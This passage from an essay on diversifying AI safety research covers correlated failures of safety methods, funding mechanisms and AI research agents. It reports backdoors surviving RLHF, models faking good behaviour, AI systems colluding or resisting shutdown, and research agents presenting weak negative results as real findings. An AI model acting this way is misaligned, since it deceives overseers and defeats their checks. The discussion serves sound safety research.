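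Later models supported part of the original idea. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the result to implausible assumptions and built a different landscape in which explorers and followers benefited from each other, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that variety helped only when the problems were difficult enough. Rosenstock and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a very different model, so this is probably the most reliable lesson from the simulations. It is a reason to want variety in the parts of AI safety that are hard to test, such as how to oversee systems much more capable than people. It is a poor guide to how many people should work on each method, because nobody can match a real field to these models' settings.

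### When methods have to back each other up

In the chemists' search, one success is enough, but AI developers can use several safety methods on the same system, so that people stay safe if one fails. Engineers call this defence in depth, and its value depends on whether the methods fail at the same time.

If two methods each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation c, the chance that both fail is

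p² + c × p × (1 − p)

The correlation, c, is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the methods always fail together. For two methods that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1% when c = 0, 5.5% when c = 0.5 and 10% when c = 1. In the last case, the second method adds no protection.

A fairly unreliable method can therefore be a better addition than a good one that resembles the default. Suppose a developer already uses a method that fails 10% of the time. Adding an equally good method whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the first method's lowers the chance that both fail to 5.5%. An independent method that failed 55% of the time would lower it by the same amount.

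The difference grows as developers add more methods. Dung and Mai give the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the methods always fail together. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats every method, adding more methods with the same weakness cannot bring the risk below 1%.

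There is already some evidence that standard methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training could fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination. Anthropic's difficulty with Claude 4 may be another case, since the preference model was poor at judging the same situations in which Claude behaved badly.

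### Which safety methods share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and judged whether each of seven conditions could make each one fail. One technique is weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor that developers hope it will surpass. Another is representation engineering, in which developers find a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty and strengthen or weaken them.

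| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to pay the safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
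| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Models draw dangerous lessons from safety training | All except Scientist AI | – |

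RLHF has five of these weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same five and are also vulnerable to collusion. A company that used all three methods would therefore have little more protection against these conditions than if it used only one. Debate shares four of RLHF's weaknesses, representation engineering shares two, and Scientist AI shares at most one. Dung and Mai are particularly interested in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness those two share is that models may draw dangerous lessons from training.

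These entries are the judgments of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They used a cross for any condition with a non-negligible chance of defeating a technique, so a small chance counts the same as a near certainty. The number of crosses that two techniques share therefore does not determine the correlation c in the formula. Other researchers might also choose different conditions, or split one condition into two, which would change the totals.

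Dung and Mai's table also contradicts their text in places. They mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but in the text they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two, and shares two of them with RLHF instead of one. They mark the effect of extreme capability on Scientist AI as unclear in the table, but conclude in the text that it is a weakness. Both discrepancies make the rivals look more different from RLHF than they may be.

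The safety tax also differs from the other conditions, because a method that no company will adopt gives no protection. Scientist AI's one definite weakness could therefore matter more than all five of RLHF's. Dung and Mai recognise this problem and suggest public funding, since a government project would be under less pressure to keep up with competitors.

Still, their broad conclusion is plausible, because the three most similar techniques all adjust a pretrained network using someone's judgments. If those judgments are wrong or the network fakes good behaviour, the same problem is likely to affect all three. Paying for a fourth technique of this kind would add a method without spreading the risk much. A funder who wants protection should therefore care more about whether methods fail in different ways than about how many there are.

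Dung and Mai add that a method can be valuable before anyone uses it. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would want a training method less likely to produce that resistance. They could switch only if somebody had already worked on such a method.

### Reasons to concentrate

Variety can spread people too thinly. In the first example, a field of 26 researchers or fewer should put everyone on the default, because each additional person still adds more there than they would elsewhere. The problem is worse when methods need a critical mass. If each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, 100 researchers could fully develop three methods, but dividing them equally among ten would bring each to only about a quarter of its potential. Nobody has measured the critical mass of any AI safety method.

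The field also gains little from variety if the rival proposals are weak. The next table keeps the 100 researchers and the default's ceiling of 60%, and changes only the rival's ceiling.

| Rival's ceiling | Best number of researchers on the rival | Gain over putting everyone on the default |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 8.6 percentage points |
| 10% | 24 | 2.0 percentage points |
| 3% | 11 | 0.2 percentage points |

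As a rival method gets worse, the ideal number of people working on it falls slowly, but the benefit of having them work on it falls fast. A funder loses little by ignoring a method with a 3% ceiling, but ignoring one with a 30% ceiling is a serious mistake. Reviewers have difficulty telling the two apart when they don't know the methods well. This is a better argument for spending money on assessing rivals carefully than for funding all of them.

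Strong evidence for one theory is another reason to concentrate the field on it. Kitcher compared putting everyone on the leading theory with dividing them between two theories, exactly one of which is true. Suppose having everyone work on the true theory is worth 10 and having everyone work on the false one is worth −10. Dividing the field has a 50% chance of settling which theory is true, which is worth 6, and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 3 on average. Putting everyone on the leading theory is worth 2 if that theory has a 60% chance of being true, and 6 if the chance is 80%. With these values, the field should concentrate once its confidence in the leading theory passes 65%.

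By that standard, interpretability researchers who were very confident in superposition were right to build on it. But Kitcher's calculation is about how large groups in a field divide their work, and it leaves out small tests by a few people. Retraining one image network to check the hypothesis would have taken very little effort away from work on autoencoders.

Some people also value a single method for its own sake, much as physicists value a theory that covers many phenomena. Fishman and Hancox-Li doubt that this reasoning applies to machine learning. Physicists have reason to expect a unified theory because all matter consists of the same few kinds of particle. Machine-learning researchers mostly choose methods because they work, so one method's success on many tasks is weaker evidence that it reflects something fundamental. Preference training, likewise, may work well on many kinds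 of request without being the right way to control a much more capable system.

Lack of time may be the most serious objection. In the earlier example about timelines, a ten-year project had about a 10% chance of finishing in time, which would cut a ceiling of 30% to 3%. According to the table, supporting such a rival would then add only 0.2 percentage points. A rival that could be ready in a year or two would keep most of its value, and at least one is urgently needed. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that no other method can yet fully replace reading models' reasoning, even though that reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they do.

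## What helps keep a research portfolio diverse?

A research portfolio is the way a funder or a field divides its resources among research programmes. A funder who wants a varied portfolio has to find rival methods, persuade people to work on them and stop funding those that fail. Klinger and colleagues think their results justify policies to keep AI research varied, but warn of problems with information, incentives and scale. All three arise in AI safety, where grant-makers may not know which neglected programme will matter, researchers may earn more elsewhere, and companies can outspend most donors. Funders in other sciences have tried several ways to overcome such problems, and economists have measured how well some of them work.

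### Longer grants, and patience with failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, pays biomedical scientists for several years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get about two years to wind down. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a particular project, and a scientist whose project produces few results will struggle to renew the grant.

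The timing of a review can determine which method a scientist chooses. Suppose an established method has a 70% chance of producing a good result each year. A new method has a 10% chance in each of the first two years, while the researcher is still building the tools, and 50% in each later year. At a review after two years, a scientist using the established method has a 91% chance of having at least one good result, compared with 19% for one using the new method. After five years, the chances are nearly 100% and about 90%.

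Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI's scientists also had about 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The keywords of their papers also changed, which suggests they had moved into new subjects.

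HHMI chooses people it expects to do well, and no adjustment can fully remove that advantage. It also gives them more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from patience. A laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso (2013) gives some support to the idea that patience itself helps. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand, and those whose pay depended only on profits in the later rounds explored more and found the best strategy more often than those on a fixed wage or a share of profits throughout. The threat of early dismissal discouraged exploration, and a severance payment reduced that effect.

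Some AI safety funding already works this way. The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowship, for example, supports doctoral students for five years. A donor who expects the critical period for AI to come within three years may find that hard to justify. But the donor can still offer a two-year grant and promise to judge the researcher on whether the experiments were informative, whatever their results.

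### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Patient funding only helps researchers who get a grant. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) asked 142 researchers at a leading medical school to each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from a set of 150 on the same group of diseases. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in an earlier paper. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The applicants' names were hidden, so reviewers could not have been reacting to reputation, though some of the novel ideas may have deserved their low scores.

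The reviewers were also harder on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. If AI safety reviewers behave the same way, specialists in preference training will be tougher on preference training than on its rivals. But Danielle Li (2017) found the opposite bias on NIH committees, whose members favoured work in their own area. They were also better at judging the quality of that work, and this advantage slightly outweighed the bias. So a funder that replaces specialists with neutral outsiders may make worse decisions.

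A different remedy is to stop averaging reviewers' scores. Suppose four reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10, and give another 10, 9, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5, but one reviewer thinks the second is outstanding. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2020) studied ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors can overrule the average. The directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer rated them highly. This gave the agency a more unusual set of projects, although the study does not establish that those projects achieved more.

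The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar aim. Its procedure for combining advisers' recommendations favours projects that one adviser is excited about over projects that all of them mildly like. However, an enthusiastic adviser may be a friend or former colleague of the applicant, which is a serious risk in a field as small as AI safety. A funder that relies on one adviser's enthusiasm therefore needs strict rules on conflicts of interest.

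### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals that reviewers can't separate. Mabrok recommends some randomness of this kind by analogy with simulated annealing, a search procedure that sometimes takes a random step to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre answer.

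Reviewers' decisions depend a good deal on chance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Reviewers' scores are still informative. Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

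The earlier example of a funder whose reviewers know the default method better than its rival can also show the downside of a lottery. Both methods attract the same number of equally good proposals, and the funder always makes the same number of grants. The lottery draws from proposals that look better than average but haven't already won a grant.

| How the funder chooses | Rival's share of grants | Average quality of funded proposals (standard deviations above the mean) |
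|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' judgment only | 9% | 1.42 |
| Reviewers' judgment, with a tenth of grants by lottery | 12% | 1.36 |
| Lottery only | 50% | 0.54 |
| Reviewers who know both methods equally well | 50% | 1.70 |

A small funding lottery costs little but doesn't help a rival research programme much. Finding reviewers who understand the rival programme helps it far more and also improves the quality of the work the funder supports. Lotteries therefore make most sense for ideas so new that nobody is qualified to review them.

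Applicants have mixed feelings about lotteries. In a survey of 126 Explorer Grant applicants, 63% accepted random selection for those grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. These answers show that a lottery is workable, but there is still little evidence on whether they lead to more unusual discoveries.

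### Reserved budgets and long lists of topics

A funder can also set money aside for particular subjects. Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded to NIH calls for research on specific topics. He found that persuading a scientist to change topic even slightly took a substantial amount of money. But the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

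In 2025, Coefficient Giving called for AI safety research in 21 areas and planned to award about $40 million over five months. The areas included jailbreaks, backdoors, models that fake good behaviour, ways of monitoring a model's internal activity, and network designs that are easier to understand. Most involved experiments on language models, but the list also included theoretical work on what training tends to produce and "moonshots" on aligning superintelligence. A list like this gives people who already train or study language models more topics to choose from, but it does much less for agent foundations, because researchers in that field would have to describe their work as a moonshot.

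The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project sets out problems and invites people from other disciplines to apply their own methods. Its research agenda covers economics, cognitive science, learning theory and interpretability, as well as the mathematical fields mentioned earlier. In February 2026 it announced its first awards, to about 60 projects in eight countries. Most of these researchers have had less than a year to work, so it is too early to judge the fund by their discoveries. But it has already brought in people who might never have applied for a job at an AI company.

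Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded one rival design through its Safeguarded AI programme. It divided the programme into mathematical and software tools for describing a system and checking proofs about it, machine learning to use those tools, and trial applications such as managing electricity grids. ARIA planned to give one new organisation about £18 million for the machine-learning part, but in late 2025 it dropped that plan and concentrated on the tools. By then, companies' own models were improving quickly at the mathematics and programming that the work required.

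ARIA redirected its money when conditions changed, as a sensible funder should. But the programme now depends more on models that companies have trained by the default method, so it offers less protection if those models turn out to be untrustworthy. Proofs that a simple program can check would reduce this danger because nobody has to trust the system that wrote them, although someone still has to decide whether they prove the right thing.

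Yoshua Bengio's LawZero is an example of an entire organisation reserved for a rival approach, Scientist AI. It started with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, which Bengio expected to cover roughly 18 months of basic research. That budget was generous for theory and small experiments, but much too small to train Scientist AI on the scale of the leading commercial models. LawZero may never be able to afford a convincing large demonstration if donors wait for one before they give more.

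### Places to publish and tools to share

Researchers in rival programmes also need somewhere to report work that doesn't raise a benchmark score. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that began in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would find it useful, so a paper doesn't have to beat existing methods. Since 2020, a workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has collected promising machine-learning ideas that failed.

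Some psychology journals decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of these studies supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a 96% success rate suggests that many negative results go unpublished. In AI safety, a newcomer can waste months on an idea that somebody else abandoned without reporting it. Arb Research tries to reduce this waste by tracking approaches that didn't work.

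Shared tools can broaden a field as well as speed it up. In the late 1990s the NIH persuaded the chemical company DuPont to relax its restrictions on certain genetically engineered mice. Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016), using other engineered mice for comparison, found that easier access brought in new researchers and led to more varied research, without reducing the creation of new kinds of mice.

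AI safety has a few similar resources. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has lent computing power to academic safety researchers. The National Deep Inference Fabric lets people study and alter the internal activity of large open models that they could not run themselves. Services like these support probing and the study of neurons as much as sparse autoencoders, because they give researchers access to a model without tying them to one method of examining it.

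### When to stop

Money reserved for a research programme can keep it going after it has failed. The people who know most about the programme usually depend on it for their salaries, and a funder that set out to be patient will find it hard to tell slow progress from no progress.

Suppose a funder gives each of two programmes, one fast and one slow, a 30% chance of being sound. The fast programme will produce a clear success in 90% of years if it is sound, and a misleading success in 20% of years if it is not. For the slow programme, the figures are 20% and 5%. After one year without success, the funder's confidence in the fast programme should fall from 30% to 5%. After three years without success, confidence in the slow programme should still be about 20%. A rule that ends every grant after one year without success would therefore suit the fast programme but end funding for the slow one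 too soon.

Funders of slow programmes therefore need to review something other than success. They can ask researchers to say in advance which finding would change their minds, and then check whether anyone has looked for it. A team studying debate might agree to cut back if dishonest debaters kept winning as the debaters became more capable. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes was this sort of test, and it worked because the team was willing to act on the result. Outside reviewers could help when a team is less willing to do so.

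How a programme ends also matters. HHMI's wind-down money and the severance payments in Ederer and Manso's experiment suggest that people take more risks if failure doesn't leave them without an income. A funder can also stop expanding a programme but keep one or two people working on it, so somebody can still teach the method if circumstances change.

None of these rules helps a promising outsider who never gets a first grant. AE Studio tried to reach such people by inviting neglected ideas from anyone, even those with no time to pursue them, and planned small prizes for the ideas experts rated highest. It also proposed a computer search of a large collection of alignment research for gaps. An ideas contest is cheap, but experts still pick the winners, and Boudreau's study suggests that they may mark down the most unusual entries. Hiding applicants' names can help an unknown person with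 a familiar idea more than an unknown person with a strange idea.

### Will AI researchers make neglected ideas cheaper to try?

AI agents may soon change what it costs to keep a rival programme alive. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents were affecting the company's research and where their performance was uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

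| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the improvement may not all come from better models. Success also varied by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

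These differences could favour some safety programmes over others. Agents could take over a lot of monitoring for a team that trains many models, but none for a mathematician working on agent foundations. Agents don't uniformly favour the default, though, because companies also need serving code, and agents did badly at it.

EconoTimes also reports that the weeks of work contributed to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The figure therefore isn't evidence that agents reduced the effort that safety research takes, and it isn't broken down by method.

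A bigger difference may be between work that a computer can score and work that it can't. UK AISI's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that AI systems already match human experts in some fields where success is easy to assess, but are still limited on tasks that are hard to verify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on the two kinds of task, and points out that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. Such evaluations could make agents look better at research as a whole than they are.

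Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

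The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards, though they had spent less than half of their budget for model use by the end. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats.

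The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are a very small sample. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one system. But AI companies have since released stronger models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

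If agents keep these habits, they could harm neglected ideas as well as help them. Imagine that a funder has agents try 100 neglected ideas, of which five are sound. The agents get a positive result for two of the sound ideas and ten of the others. People then have 12 ideas to examine instead of 100, and each has a 17% chance of being sound, up from 5%. That is a gain if nobody would otherwise have tried any of them. But three sound ideas have now failed a trial. A failed trial should lower the estimated chance that an idea is sound only from 5% to 3.4%, yet a busy grant-maker may treat it as conclusive.

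Some rivals can avoid this more easily than others. Computers can check proofs, so AI labour could help with the mathematical side of agent foundations and guaranteed-safe AI. It may be less useful for choosing the definitions that make a theorem worth proving. Research on neurons has already benefited, because computers can also check descriptions of neurons. Preference training has plenty of benchmarks, and agents could produce an almost unlimited number of small improvements to it.

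Mabrok thinks AI could strengthen lock-in in science or help science escape it. Which happens depends largely on who pays for the agents' time and who judges their work. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, more than most independent researchers could afford. A funder could offer rival programmes the same amount of agent time, and pay people who know each programme to check the agents' work before anyone counts a failed trial against an idea.
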